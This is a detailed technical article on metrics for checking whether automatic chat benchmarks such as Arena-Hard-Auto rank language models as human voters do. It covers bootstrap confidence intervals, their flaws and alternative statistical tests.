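# Separability, agreement with confidence and Brier score as tests of chat benchmarks

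## Why rank correlation was not enough to validate a chat benchmark

Separability, agreement with confidence and the pair rank Brier score are three metrics for judging whether an automatic test ranks chatbots in the same order as people do. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the voting site Chatbot Arena, introduced them in an April 2024 blog post, *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, along with a new test, Arena-Hard-Auto. That June, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, by Li, Chiang and colleagues, defined the metrics formally. Before these metrics, a common measure was rank correlation, a single number for how similar two orderings are.

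A chat benchmark is a fixed set of open-ended prompts used to score models' answers automatically. One prompt in Li and colleagues' paper asks for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video. Such a request has no answer key, unlike the multiple-choice questions of older tests such as MMLU, so a second language model, called the judge, usually does the scoring. The judge either grades each answer by itself or compares two answers and picks one. When comparing, it normally sets every model's answers against those of the same baseline model, and a model's score is roughly how often it beats that baseline.

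### From votes to a reference ranking

A judge's preferences may differ from people's, and votes from Chatbot Arena provide a way to check. Visitors to the site, which opened in 2023, type any prompt they like, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site later became LMArena and then Arena. It now publishes leaderboards for ten arenas and hundreds of models, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* has entries into October 2026.

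The votes are wins and losses between pairs, and no model meets all the others equally often. To get one ranking out of them Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor i a strength βᵢ and sets the chance that i beats j to

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

Two equally strong models each have a 50% chance of winning. A strength gap of 1.10 gives the stronger model a 75% chance, or odds of 3 to 1. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Since only gaps matter and gaps add up, the fit also gives odds for pairs that were never compared directly. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A should beat C at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. The leaderboard ranks models by fitted strength on a given date, and it serves as the reference ranking when researchers check a chat benchmark against it.

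Developers want a substitute for human votes mainly because votes are slow and expensive to collect. According to LMSYS, ranking one model on Chatbot Arena takes more than 10,000 prompts at a "very high" cost, while Arena-Hard-Auto takes 1,000 automatic judgments and costs $25. A developer with a dozen checkpoints from one training run can hardly enter them all on a public site and wait. Existing votes don't help either, because they are about answers from older models. LMSYS wrote that developers use benchmarks for choosing between models, "not ground truth certification of performance". For that purpose, a benchmark has to rank models correctly and show users when it cannot distinguish between two of them.

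### What a rank correlation measures

Spearman's coefficient starts from the difference d between a model's rank on the benchmark and its rank in the reference. For n models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

so that identical orders give 1 and exactly reversed orders give −1. *Arena Learning* (2024), which describes a simulated offline version of Chatbot Arena, uses it in just this role. Kendall's coefficient counts pairs instead. Take the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtract the number they put in opposite orders, and divide by the number of all pairs, n(n − 1)/2.

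Suppose people rank five models, from best to worst, as A, B, C, D, E, and each model gets the same score on benchmark X as on benchmark Y. The benchmarks differ only in the 95% confidence intervals around the scores.

| Model | Reference rank | Score on X and Y | Interval on X | Interval on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 70 | 68–72 | 58–82 |
| B | 2 | 60 | 58–62 | 48–72 |
| C | 3 | 62 | 60–64 | 50–74 |
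| D | 4 | 50 | 48–52 | 38–62 |
| E | 5 | 40 | 38–42 | 28–52 |

Both benchmarks swap B and C. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9 for both. Nine of the ten pairs are in the right order, so Kendall's coefficient is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 for both. But on X, the only intervals that overlap are those of B and C, the pair it ranks wrongly, while on Y, every pair overlaps except A and E. Someone choosing between A and D therefore learns something from X but almost nothing from Y. If the intervals shrank to half a point either side, those of B and C would no longer overlap and the wrong order would become a confident error, but both coefficients would stay the same.

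On the first Arena-Hard-Auto leaderboard, six models that were also in the validation study (GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613, Claude 2.0, DBRX, Mixtral-8x7B, Yi-34B and Claude 2.1) scored between 22.8 and 24.8, with confidence intervals of about two points either way. The intervals overlap for all fifteen pairs of these models. Rank correlation ignores this overlap and uses the printed order, so chance differences in how the six are ordered can raise or lower the coefficient without reflecting the quality of the benchmark.

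LMSYS's second complaint was that Spearman's coefficient is too lenient about fine distinctions among the top models, the ones that interest developers most. With twenty models, swapping first and second place lowers the coefficient by only 0.0015. Even if all ten adjacent pairs were swapped (first with second, third with fourth, and so on), the coefficient would still be 0.985 (own arithmetic). Kendall's coefficient is stricter, at 0.895, but it doesn't account for uncertainty either.

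Recomputing the coefficient many times on resampled data would give it a confidence interval, which would show how far off the correlation might be. This would only partly fix the problem, because the interval would not show which pairs of models the benchmark ranks reliably. A developer choosing between two models needs to know that about the pair in question.

### The 2024 validation study

LMSYS built the benchmark it wanted to validate from 200,000 user queries in Chatbot Arena. Software sorted the queries into more than 4,000 topics, and language models scored each prompt against seven criteria, such as specificity and domain knowledge. LMSYS then chose 500 prompts, two from each of 250 high-scoring topics. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, first writes its own answer to a prompt. It then compares the tested model's answer with the baseline answer from GPT-4-0314 and picks one of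 five labels, ranging from a strong preference for one answer, through a near tie, to a strong preference for the other. It judges each prompt twice, with the order of the answers reversed, in case it favours one position. A Bradley-Terry fit converts the 1,000 judgments into a win rate against the baseline, whose own score is 50 by construction. Scores ranged from 3.0 for Gemma-2B to 82.6 for the April 2024 version of GPT-4-Turbo.

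LMSYS used two established chat benchmarks for comparison. In MT-Bench, a judge grades each of a model's 160 answers separately, out of ten. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes AlpacaEval 2.0 as having 805 prompts, for each of which a judge compares the model's answer with one from GPT-4-Turbo. Its length-controlled (LC) win rate uses a statistical correction to remove the judge's bias toward long answers.

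LMSYS needed models with scores on every benchmark being compared, so it took the top 20 models on Chatbot Arena on 13 April 2024 that were also on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. They ranged from GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus down to Vicuna-33B and Llama-2-70B-chat, and made 190 pairs. The reference ranking was Chatbot Arena's English-only leaderboard.

Separability is the share of all model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals on the benchmark do not overlap. The intervals come from a bootstrap, which recomputes the scores many times on resampled data. Agreement with confidence gives each model pair +1 if the benchmark and the reference confidently rank the two models in the same order, −1 if they confidently rank them in opposite orders, and 0 if either has no confident order, then averages these values over the pairs. The pair rank Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability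 the benchmark assigns to one model ranking below another and the reference result, which is 1 if that model does rank below the other and 0 if it does not. A lower Brier score is better.

The published results in the next table all date from June 2024, except the second row of agreement scores, which Li and colleagues published in October.

| | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval 2.0 LC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
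| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Agreement with confidence, June 2024 | 89.1% | 81.2% | 26.1% |
| Agreement with confidence, October 2024 | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Pair rank Brier score | 0.069 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Spearman correlation | 94.1% | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Judgments per model | 1,000 | 800 | 160 |
| Cost per model | $25 | $10 | $10 |

LMSYS used MT-Bench to argue for the new metrics. MT-Bench matches human votes well by Spearman correlation. At 91.3%, it scores slightly higher than AlpacaEval and less than three points below Arena-Hard-Auto. But its agreement with confidence is only 26.1%, mostly because it gives few confident verdicts. It separates 22.6% of the 190 model pairs, or 43, and leaves 147 undecided, compared with 32 for AlpacaEval and 24 for Arena-Hard-Auto (own arithmetic from the percentages). Chatbot Arena itself, with all its votes, separates 85.8% of the pairs,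 or 163.

The blog post describes MT-Bench's result as a fall "from 91.3% to 22.6%" once confidence intervals are taken into account. The second number looks like a slip, since the post's table gives 22.6% as the separability and 26.1% as the agreement. The October revision still has 22.6% in the text, but 26.6% in the table. Calling the result a fall is also a little unfair to MT-Bench, because a Spearman coefficient and an average of +1, 0 and −1 are on different scales, and an undecided pair lowers the average without being a mistake. The comparison does show that a benchmark can rank twenty models nearly correctly overall and still be of little use for deciding between most pairs of them, and this narrower point is enough for the argument.

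Arena-Hard-Auto comes first on every metric, including Spearman correlation, so a reader with only that correlation would have picked the same winner, though by a slim margin. The metrics differ on second place. AlpacaEval is far ahead of MT-Bench on separability and agreement, but MT-Bench has the better Brier score and correlation. Li and colleagues did not present any single metric as sufficient and recommended reading them together. That is sensible advice, but a developer choosing between AlpacaEval and MT-Bench must still decide which metrics matter for the purpose.

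### Later versions of the paper and the benchmark

In the October revision of *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the agreement scores of all three benchmarks are higher than in June, by 1.6% to 2.0% of their June values (own arithmetic). Because the benchmarks use different prompts and judges, such similar increases suggest a change in something they share, such as the reference ranking or the set of pairs that count. The increases barely affect the comparison between the benchmarks.

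The June abstract led with 89.1% agreement with human preference rankings, at a cost of $25. The October abstract has a "98.6% correlation with human preference rankings" and a cost of $20. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) kept the October abstract unchanged for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The two percentages measure different things, though readers comparing the abstracts may mistake the change for an improvement of nine points. It is also odd that a paper which sets out the weaknesses of rank correlation should advertise a correlation. If the 98.6% were a Spearman coefficient over twenty models, it would be compatible with nine reversed pairs of neighbours (own arithmetic, by the formula above).

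These results all come from version 0.1 of Arena-Hard-Auto and models of early 2024, and nearly every part of the benchmark has since changed. Version 2.0 dates from spring 2025, according to the file history of LMArena's *arena-hard-viewer*, a tool for browsing the judges' verdicts. It has two subsets, which *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes as 500 hard prompts, mostly open-ended software engineering and mathematics, and 250 creative-writing prompts. The baseline model for the hard prompts is now o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, instead of GPT-4-0314. According to Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, the project's documentation names Google's Gemini 2.5 as the official judge and GPT-4.1 as an alternative. The official scores also use style control, which adds answer length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model so that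 a model's strength excludes credit for long or neatly formatted answers.

LMArena does not appear to have published separability, agreement or Brier figures for version 2.0. In January 2026, the third-party tracker SourcePulse recorded in *arena-hard-auto by lmarena* that the project's description still listed the three metrics among its features, but the version 2.0 leaderboards consist of win rates and their intervals. A new validation is unlikely soon. SourcePulse found no code changes in the preceding six months, and in May 2026 the collection page of LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* still listed the dataset's last update as 1 May 2025. Anyone who cites 89.1% or 90.9% in support of a version 2.0 score is relying on a test that used different prompts, a different judge and a different baseline model.

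LMArena has played down the link between the benchmark and the human votes. In 2025, critics of Chatbot Arena reported that a model improved by 112% on Arena-Hard after training on the site's data. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that Arena-Hard is a static benchmark of 500 items with a judge and no human labels, and is "not representative of Chatbot Arena". This reply comes from one side of a dispute, and it does not strictly contradict the 2024 results. A benchmark may rank twenty very different models much as voters do and still exaggerate how much one model gains from one kind of training data. But the reply points to a limit of the validation, which compared finished models and did not test whether a gain on the benchmark means an equal gain with voters.

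The original objection to rank correlation applies to version 2.0 too. Yorke had GPT-4.1 judge the same GPT-4.1 mini answers three times on the same day, changing nothing between runs, and the scores differed by about a point. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, then 7th, then 11th against LMArena's published results for 27 other models, because several models near it have scores within about two points of one another. A jump of four places would matter to anyone choosing a model by its rank, but if the other 27 models keep their order, the Spearman correlation between the first and second leaderboards is still 0.995 (own calculation).

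## How the confidence intervals are computed

All three metrics depend on an estimate of how much a model's score could have varied by chance. For Arena-Hard-Auto, this estimate comes from bootstrapping the judge's verdicts, which produces both the 95% confidence intervals and the forecast probabilities in the Brier score. The released code resamples smaller units than the paper describes, which makes the intervals too narrow.

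### From 1,000 verdicts to a score

Each of the judge's 1,000 verdicts on a model is a strong win, a win, a tie, a loss or a strong loss against the baseline. LMSYS wanted a big loss to lower a model's score more than a small one, and reported that this helped to separate models. By default, the scoring code for version 0.1 enters a strong verdict as three identical rows in the results table and any other verdict as one row. It then fits the Bradley-Terry model to the rows of all models together, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss.

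The Bradley-Terry step does less than it seems to. Every row involves the baseline, so the only link between two other models is how each did against it. The strength that best fits a model's rows is simply the one that reproduces its share of wins. The score, as a win rate against the baseline, is therefore (own derivation)

score = (3·SW + W + T/2) / (3·SW + W + T + L + 3·SL)

where SW, W, T, L and SL are the numbers of strong wins, wins, ties, losses and strong losses. LMSYS wrote that bootstrapping the comparisons of all models together was more stable than looking only at the win rate against the baseline. It is hard to see why it would be, since in this design the pooled fit and the separate (weighted) win rates are the same numbers.

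Suppose a model has 100 strong wins, 200 wins, 200 ties, 300 losses and 200 strong losses. The 1,000 verdicts become 1,600 rows, and the score is 600/1,600, or 37.5%. With equal weights it would be 40%.

The scoring rule can spread models further apart than their average verdicts do. A public copy of LMArena's judgments lists each model's average verdict on a scale from 0 to 1, apparently with the five levels equally spaced. The April 2024 version of GPT-4-Turbo averages 0.68 and Mistral Large 0.44, a gap of about 25 points out of 100. On the leaderboard they score 82.6 and 37.7, a gap of about 45. The leaderboard gap is larger partly because of the triple weight and partly because the leaderboard counts an ordinary win as a full win rather than three quarters of one.

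### Resampling the results

The code draws rows at random with replacement until it has as many as it started with, so some rows appear several times and others not at all. It then refits the scores on this new table. It does this 100 times, and the 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of a model's 100 scores. For GPT-4-0613, which scored 37.9, the interval is 35.7 to 39.9.

If the rows were independent, the interval would show how much the score might have changed with a different random sample of prompts that pass LMSYS's difficulty filter. These prompts are a much narrower group than everything people ask chatbots.

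A hundred resamples is few for this purpose. Each end of the interval falls between the third and fourth most extreme of the 100 values on its side, so the ends are noisy. If the resampled scores are roughly normal, the standard deviation of each end is about 14% of its distance from the score (own calculation).

The published leaderboards show the effect. Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 17.8 and Tulu-2-DPO-70B scored 15.0 on both the April 2024 leaderboard from LMSYS and the October one in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. In April their intervals overlapped, because Gemini's began at 16.1 and Tulu's ended at 16.2. In October Gemini's began at 16.6 and Tulu's ended at 16.3, so the pair counted as separated, though the verdicts had presumably not changed. More resamples would fix this with little extra work, since they need no new judgments. Chatbot Arena's own leaderboards now use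 a closed-form calculation, according to *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of its ranking software.

### Resampling rows or prompts

A bootstrap gives correct intervals only if the units it draws are independent. The appendix of *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* defines the bootstrap as resampling the benchmark's prompts. But the released code first replaces each strong verdict with three identical rows, then resamples rows. It therefore treats both the three copies of a strong verdict and the two verdicts on a prompt as independent.

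The effect of copying is easiest to see when it applies to every row. The average of m independent verdicts, each with variance v, has a standard error of √(v/m). If every verdict appears k times, the average stays the same, but a bootstrap over the km rows gives

√(v/(km)) = √(v/m) / √k

so the interval shrinks by a factor of √k. With three copies of everything it would be 1.73 times too narrow, although nobody had collected any new data.

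Arena-Hard-Auto copies only the strong verdicts, so the factor is smaller. A strong verdict that enters or leaves the sample as a whole contributes 3² = 9 times as much to the variance as an ordinary one, but as three separate rows it contributes only 3 times as much. Let s be the share of strong verdicts, and assume that strong and ordinary verdicts lie about equally far from the model's score. The interval is then too narrow by a factor of (own derivation)

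√((1 + 8s) / (1 + 2s))

This is 1.22 if 10% of verdicts are strong and 1.46 if 30% are. (The code also duplicates every row inside the Bradley-Terry fit in order to split ties. That happens after the resampling, so it doesn't affect the interval.)

Treating the two verdicts on a prompt as independent makes the interval too narrow by a further factor of √(1 + r), where r is the correlation between them. This factor is 1 for uncorrelated verdicts and 1.41 for identical ones. The correlation is probably well above zero, since the judge reads the same two answers both times and only their order changes.

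For the invented model above, with its score of 37.5, the interval depends on the unit as follows (own calculation).

| Unit resampled | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rows, as in the released code | ±2.2 |
| Whole verdicts | ±3.3 |
| Whole prompts, r = 0.5 | ±4.0 |
| Whole prompts, r = 1 | ±4.7 |

The first row is close to the published interval for GPT-4-0613, which had a similar score. That interval extends 2.2 points below the score and 2.0 above it. A thousand independent verdicts of equal weight, without ties, would give about ±3.0 at that score. The published width is consistent with the code, but it doesn't prove that copying narrowed the interval, because ties legitimately narrow an interval too.

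Even prompts may not be fully independent, because LMSYS drew two from each of 250 topics. A strict bootstrap would resample topics. But two prompts on one topic are probably much less alike than two verdicts on the same answers, so the dependence between prompts should matter less than the dependence between verdicts.

Resampling prompts would also help compare models. Each resample would contain the same prompts for every model, so one with many prompts on which the baseline did badly would raise all the scores. The difference between two models would then vary less than if their scores varied independently. The released code draws each model's rows independently, so it doesn't capture these shared changes. Resampling prompts would widen the individual intervals but might make some comparisons more certain.

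The LMSYS leaderboard can be used to estimate roughly how much the narrow intervals affect the validation study. Its printed intervals separate 167 of the 190 pairs, one more than the published separability of 87.4% implies. If every interval except the baseline's were 1.5 times as wide, they would separate 159 pairs (83.7%), and at twice the width about 77% (own counts).

AlpacaEval's separability was 83.2%, or 158 pairs. It has only one judgment per prompt, so its intervals don't have the problem of paired verdicts. Arena-Hard-Auto's lead over AlpacaEval in separability could therefore be entirely due to how the code resamples. Using a single widening factor for all models is crude, though, and only a new bootstrap over prompts would show whether the lead is real. MT-Bench's separability was 22.6%, so Arena-Hard-Auto's lead over it is far too large to be due to resampling alone.

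### One judgment per prompt instead of two

An appendix table in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* comes close to a natural test of what the second judgment adds. For a comparison with random sets of prompts, the judge saw each prompt only once, with the baseline's answer first. The same 20 models gave these results:

| | One judgment per prompt | Two judgments per prompt |
|---|---|---|
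| Separability | 80.5% | 87.4% |
| Separated pairs (own arithmetic) | 153 | 166 |
| Pair rank Brier score | 0.069 | 0.069 |

The second judgment produced 13 more separated pairs without improving the forecasts of the human ranking. This would be expected if the second verdict mostly repeated the first, because resampling rows narrows the interval by a factor of about √2 when the number of verdicts doubles, even if the new verdicts add no information.

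Another possible explanation is that the second judgment does make the scores more precise, but its effects on the Brier score cancel out. Greater precision would improve the forecasts for pairs that the judge ranks as people do. For pairs that the judge ranks the other way because of some bias, greater precision would make the wrong forecast more confident and worsen the Brier score.

The test changed the order of the answers as well as the number of judgments. With the baseline always first, any preference the judge has for the first or second answer affects every score, whereas two judgments in opposite orders largely average it out. Widening the printed intervals by a factor of √2 without changing the scores reduces the number of separated pairs only from 167 to 161 (own count). That is about half of the published drop, so the scores probably changed too.

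A cleaner test would keep both judgments and compare a bootstrap over rows with one over prompts on the same data. Anyone with the stored judgments could run it without paying for new ones.

### The baseline's zero-width interval

GPT-4-0314 was both the baseline and one of the 20 models in the validation study. The code resets the baseline's strength to the same value in every resample, so its interval runs from 50.0 to 50.0. GPT-4-0314 is in 19 of the 190 pairs, and each of these counts as separated if the other model's interval excludes 50.

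This is reasonable for those pairs because a model's score is its result against the baseline, so its own interval already contains all the sampling error in that comparison. But it makes the test easier to pass. To count as separated, a model with an interval of ±2.2 has to be more than 2.2 points from the baseline, but more than 4.4 points from another model with an equally wide interval. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 46.8, with an interval ending at 49.0, so it counts as separated from the baseline. If the baseline also had an interval of ±2.2, the two intervals would overlap.

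In the validation study this made little difference. The printed intervals separate the baseline from all 19 other models, and only the separation from Claude 3 Sonnet depends on the zero width. Leaving out these 19 pairs would lower separability from 87.4% to 86.0% (own arithmetic).

The zero width hides a source of variation. GPT-4-0314 answered each prompt only once, and every other model is compared against those same 500 answers. If it happened to answer a prompt poorly, all the other models benefit. Kargi and Salinas (2026) point out in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* that the choice of baseline matters too. A judge's preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, in which case a different baseline can change the ranking. A baseline that is much too strong or too weak wins or loses nearly every comparison, so the results hardly distinguish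 the other models.

### What the interval leaves out

The intervals' largest omission is systematic bias in the judge. When LMSYS replaced GPT-4-Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, Yi-34B rose from 23.1 to 46.6 and Claude 3 Sonnet from 46.8 to 63.6, while GPT-4-0613 fell from 37.9 to 30.6. Yi-34B's original interval was only about two points either way. Resampling cannot reveal this bias, because every resample is drawn from the same judge's verdicts.

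The triple weight probably contributes to such shifts. LMSYS found that Claude was reluctant to call one answer significantly better than another, so changing the judge also changes how many verdicts count three times.

The problem persists with newer judges. Kargi and Salinas report that on the May 2026 Arena-Hard leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 ranked 2nd with a win rate of 79.0% ± 2% under one judge, but 8th with 49.1% ± 2.5% under another.

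The interval also doesn't account for anything that affects a model's whole run, such as the system prompt. In one test by LMSYS, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 23.2, but it scored 29.9 when a system prompt asked it for more detail. A model run with different settings may therefore score well outside its interval.

Each model answers a prompt only once, and a second attempt might be better or worse. This randomness adds to the spread of results from prompt to prompt, so a bootstrap over prompts would include it, but wouldn't show how much of the interval comes from it. A bootstrap over rows includes only part of it, because both verdicts on a prompt concern the same answer, and one lucky answer can count as two independent successes.

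Noise in the judge works similarly, and it seems to have been small for the original judge. LMSYS had GPT-4-Turbo judge the same GPT-3.5 Turbo answers three times at temperature 0, which is meant to make its output as repeatable as possible. The scores were 23.05, 22.93 and 22.75. Their standard deviation is 0.15 points, compared with a bootstrap standard error of about 1.1, so even adding this noise on top would widen the interval by less than 1% (own calculation). But this test covered only one model and one judge, and in Yorke's repeat runs with GPT-4.1 on version 2.0, the scores differed by about a point.

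### Intervals for an imperfect judge

To find out how far a judge's scores are from people's, one needs human votes. Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of them on the models under test. It takes the judge's average score on all N prompts and corrects it by the average difference between people and the judge on n prompts that both have judged. The squared standard error is roughly

Var(judge) / N + Var(human − judge) / n

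so the interval now includes uncertainty about the judge's bias. Boyeau and colleagues applied the approach to Bradley-Terry strengths in *AutoEval Done Right* (2025), which Kargi and Salinas cite among earlier methods.

The drawback is that the second term is usually large. If the difference between people and the judge has a standard deviation of 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, 200 human votes leave an uncertainty of about ±7 points from that term alone (own calculation). A developer who wanted to avoid collecting votes would also have to collect some for every new model.

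Kargi and Salinas avoid this by using votes on older models. They took 55 models from Chatbot Arena and had each of eight judges score about 25,000 pairs of answers, with each model facing many opponents instead of one baseline. They compared the judges' ratings with the human ones on the Elo scale, a rescaled form of Bradley-Terry strength on which a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1.

When each verdict counted only as a win, tie or loss, the judges ranked the models mostly in the right order, with Spearman correlations between 0.87 and 0.98. But the ratings were off by 28 to 63 Elo points on average, depending on the judge, and tended to be too high for strong models and too low for weak ones. Kargi and Salinas attribute these errors to counting a narrow win the same as a decisive one.

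Their first correction is to replace each verdict with a probability. If the judge scores answer A higher than answer B by s points, A receives

1 / (1 + e^−βs)

of a win, where β comes from fitting the judge's scores to human votes on other models. With β = 0.5, close to the value for most of the judges, a lead of one point counts as 0.62 of a win and a lead of four points as 0.88 (own arithmetic). This reduced the average error from 45.9 to 17.9 Elo points and hardly changed the rankings. Arena-Hard-Auto's triple weight also takes the strength of a preference into account, but nobody fitted the number three to human votes, and an ordinary win still counts in full.

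The second correction, split conformal prediction, produces the interval. For each model that already has a human rating, it divides the error of the judge-based rating by that rating's bootstrap standard error. It then picks one of the largest of these ratios. With 27 models and a target of 90%, it picks the second largest. The interval for a new model is its judge-based rating plus or minus that ratio times its own standard error. The judge's past errors therefore determine how much wider this interval is than the bootstrap interval.

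In tests on models left out of this calibration, the intervals contained the human rating 92% to 96% of the time. For the typical model, they were 74 to 143 Elo points wide, depending on the judge, compared with 132 to 261 without the first correction. Even a 74-point interval is wide for comparing similar models, because a model rated at the top of it would beat one rated at the bottom in about 60% of votes (own calculation).

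One could try something similar with the 2024 validation study, but its 20 models are barely enough. The baseline has to be left out because its standard error is zero. For a 95% interval, the rule then uses the largest of the remaining 19 ratios, so a single badly predicted model would determine the width of every new interval (own calculation).

The guarantee also holds only on average, and only if new models resemble the old ones. Kargi and Salinas warn that it may fail for new model families or different prompts, and that their method does not remove a judge's bias toward models of its own family. The guarantee also would not cover a model trained to score well with the judge, because the judge's errors on older models would then be poor predictors of its error on the new one.

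## Separability: what non-overlapping intervals reward

Separability is the only one of the three metrics that uses no human votes. If model i's 95% interval on the benchmark runs from Lᵢ to Uᵢ, then for n models

S = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ 1[Lᵢ > Uⱼ or Lⱼ > Uᵢ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of models, and the bracket equals 1 if the two intervals are disjoint and 0 if they overlap. A benchmark that ranked every model backwards would have the same separability as one that ranked them correctly, as long as its intervals were equally narrow.

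### Four models worked by hand

These four models were close together on the April 2024 leaderboard from LMSYS.

| Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46.8 | 44.7–49.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 41.5 | 38.7–44.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 41.1 | 38.6–43.5 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 37.9 | 35.7–39.9 |

Sonnet's interval starts at 44.7, above the end of every other interval, so its three pairs all count as separated. The margin over Haiku is only 0.7 points. The other three intervals all overlap one another. That makes three separated pairs out of six, or a separability of 50%. The 20 models in the validation study were more spread out, which is one reason why their figure was 87.4%. (Haiku and Llama-3-70B were not among them.)

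Two models that are separated in one run of the benchmark can overlap in another. In the October 2024 leaderboard in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Llama-3-70B scores 46.6, well above the top of its April interval. Its average answer length also rose from 583 to 591 tokens, so the new score probably comes from a new set of answers. With the October intervals, Llama's interval overlaps Sonnet's and no longer overlaps Haiku's or GPT-4-0613's, which changes three of the six results.

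### Overlap is stricter than a test of the difference

The usual way to test whether two scores differ by more than chance is to divide the gap between them by its standard error, which gives z. A z above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level, which means that two equally good models would produce a gap this large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time.

Let σA and σB be the standard errors of two scores. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(σA² + σB²), so the test requires

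gap > 1.96 · √(σA² + σB²)

Each 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so for the intervals not to overlap one needs

gap > 1.96 · (σA + σB)

The second threshold is higher unless one standard error is zero, for the same reason that the two shorter sides of a right triangle are together longer than the hypotenuse. With equal standard errors it is higher by a factor of √2, so models count as separated only if z is above 2.77, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006 instead of 0.05. The non-overlap rule therefore tests pairs that include the baseline model, whose interval has zero width, at the usual 5% level, and most other pairs at close to 0.6%.

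Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, compared checking intervals for overlap with the standard test in general. Whenever the intervals fail to overlap, the standard test also finds a difference, but it can also find one when they do overlap, so checking for overlap misses more real differences. They advised against using the overlap check for formal tests unless the analyst knows its deficiencies and lacks the information for a better method. LMSYS had that information, because it had every verdict on every prompt.

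For the four models, dividing the width of each interval by 3.92 gives an approximate standard error. The discussion of paired tests below explains the last column of the table (own calculations).

| Pair | Gap | Intervals | z if errors are independent | z if errors correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, GPT-4-0613 | 8.9 | Separate | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| Sonnet, Llama-3-70B | 5.7 | Separate | 3.4 | 4.8 |
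| Sonnet, Haiku | 5.3 | Separate | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Haiku, GPT-4-0613 | 3.6 | Overlap | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3-70B, GPT-4-0613 | 3.2 | Overlap | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Haiku, Llama-3-70B | 0.4 | Overlap | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The 95% intervals for Haiku and GPT-4-0613 overlap by 1.2 points, yet the scores differ at z = 2.1 (p = 0.04). *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) gives a rule for judging this without a calculation. Two independent 95% intervals can overlap by about half the length of one arm before p reaches 0.05. The facing arms of these two intervals average 2.4 points, so the overlap is exactly half an arm and the rule gives nearly the same answer as the test.

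Another remedy is to draw different intervals. If two equally precise scores have 83% intervals that just touch, the scores differ at about the 5% level. The blog post *independent t tests and the 83 confidence interval* (2014) offers this as a trick for reading charts. In *Comparative Confidence Intervals*, Corotto calls the usual rule an "overlap myth" and explains how to calculate intervals that would make it true, an idea he traces to the statistician John Tukey.

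In the validation study, the strictness of the non-overlap rule barely lowered Arena-Hard-Auto's separability. The printed intervals separate 167 of the 190 pairs, and testing the difference at the 5% level adds only three more (own count). Fifteen of the 23 overlapping pairs come from the six models that scored between 22.8 and 24.8, and most of those could not be separated by any reasonable test. The rule may have lowered MT-Bench's separability more. MT-Bench separated only 43 pairs, and its wide intervals leave more room for pairs that overlap but still differ significantly. If so, a fairer test would reduce Arena-Hard-Auto's lead, though it would hardly close a gap of more than 120 pairs.

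The strictness also compensates for intervals that are too narrow because they come from resampling rows instead of prompts. If the true standard errors are 1.5 times the reported ones, intervals that just touch correspond to a z of 1.85, or p = 0.06, which is close to the 5% readers would expect. This is a coincidence that depends on the size of the error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. At that size, touching intervals would correspond to a p-value between 0.10 and 0.27 (own calculation).

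### A paired test on shared prompts

The calculations so far assume that the errors in two models' scores are independent. They probably aren't, since the shared prompts and baseline answers tend to move all the scores up or down together.

A paired test uses this. It subtracts one model's result from the other's on each prompt and calculates the standard error of those differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the equivalent formula

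SE(A − B) = √(σA² + σB² − 2ρ·σA·σB)

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results across prompts, and recommends the paired version wherever it is practicable. The higher the correlation, the smaller the standard error. In the last column of the table above, where ρ is 0.5, the test finds a difference in five of the six pairs, compared with three for the overlap rule. Only Haiku and Llama-3-70B remain undecided.

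The overlap rule would be exactly a 5% test if ρ were −1, because the standard error in the formula would then be σA + σB. This would require one model to do well on precisely the prompts where the other did badly, which is about the least likely case when both models answer the same prompts.

(Miller's own example of the benefit contains a slip. For a correlation of 0.5 he reports that pairing cuts the variance by a third, but his formula cuts it by half. He then estimates that an evaluation needs about 969 questions to detect a three-point difference with 80% probability. With the corrected variance, the figure is 727.)

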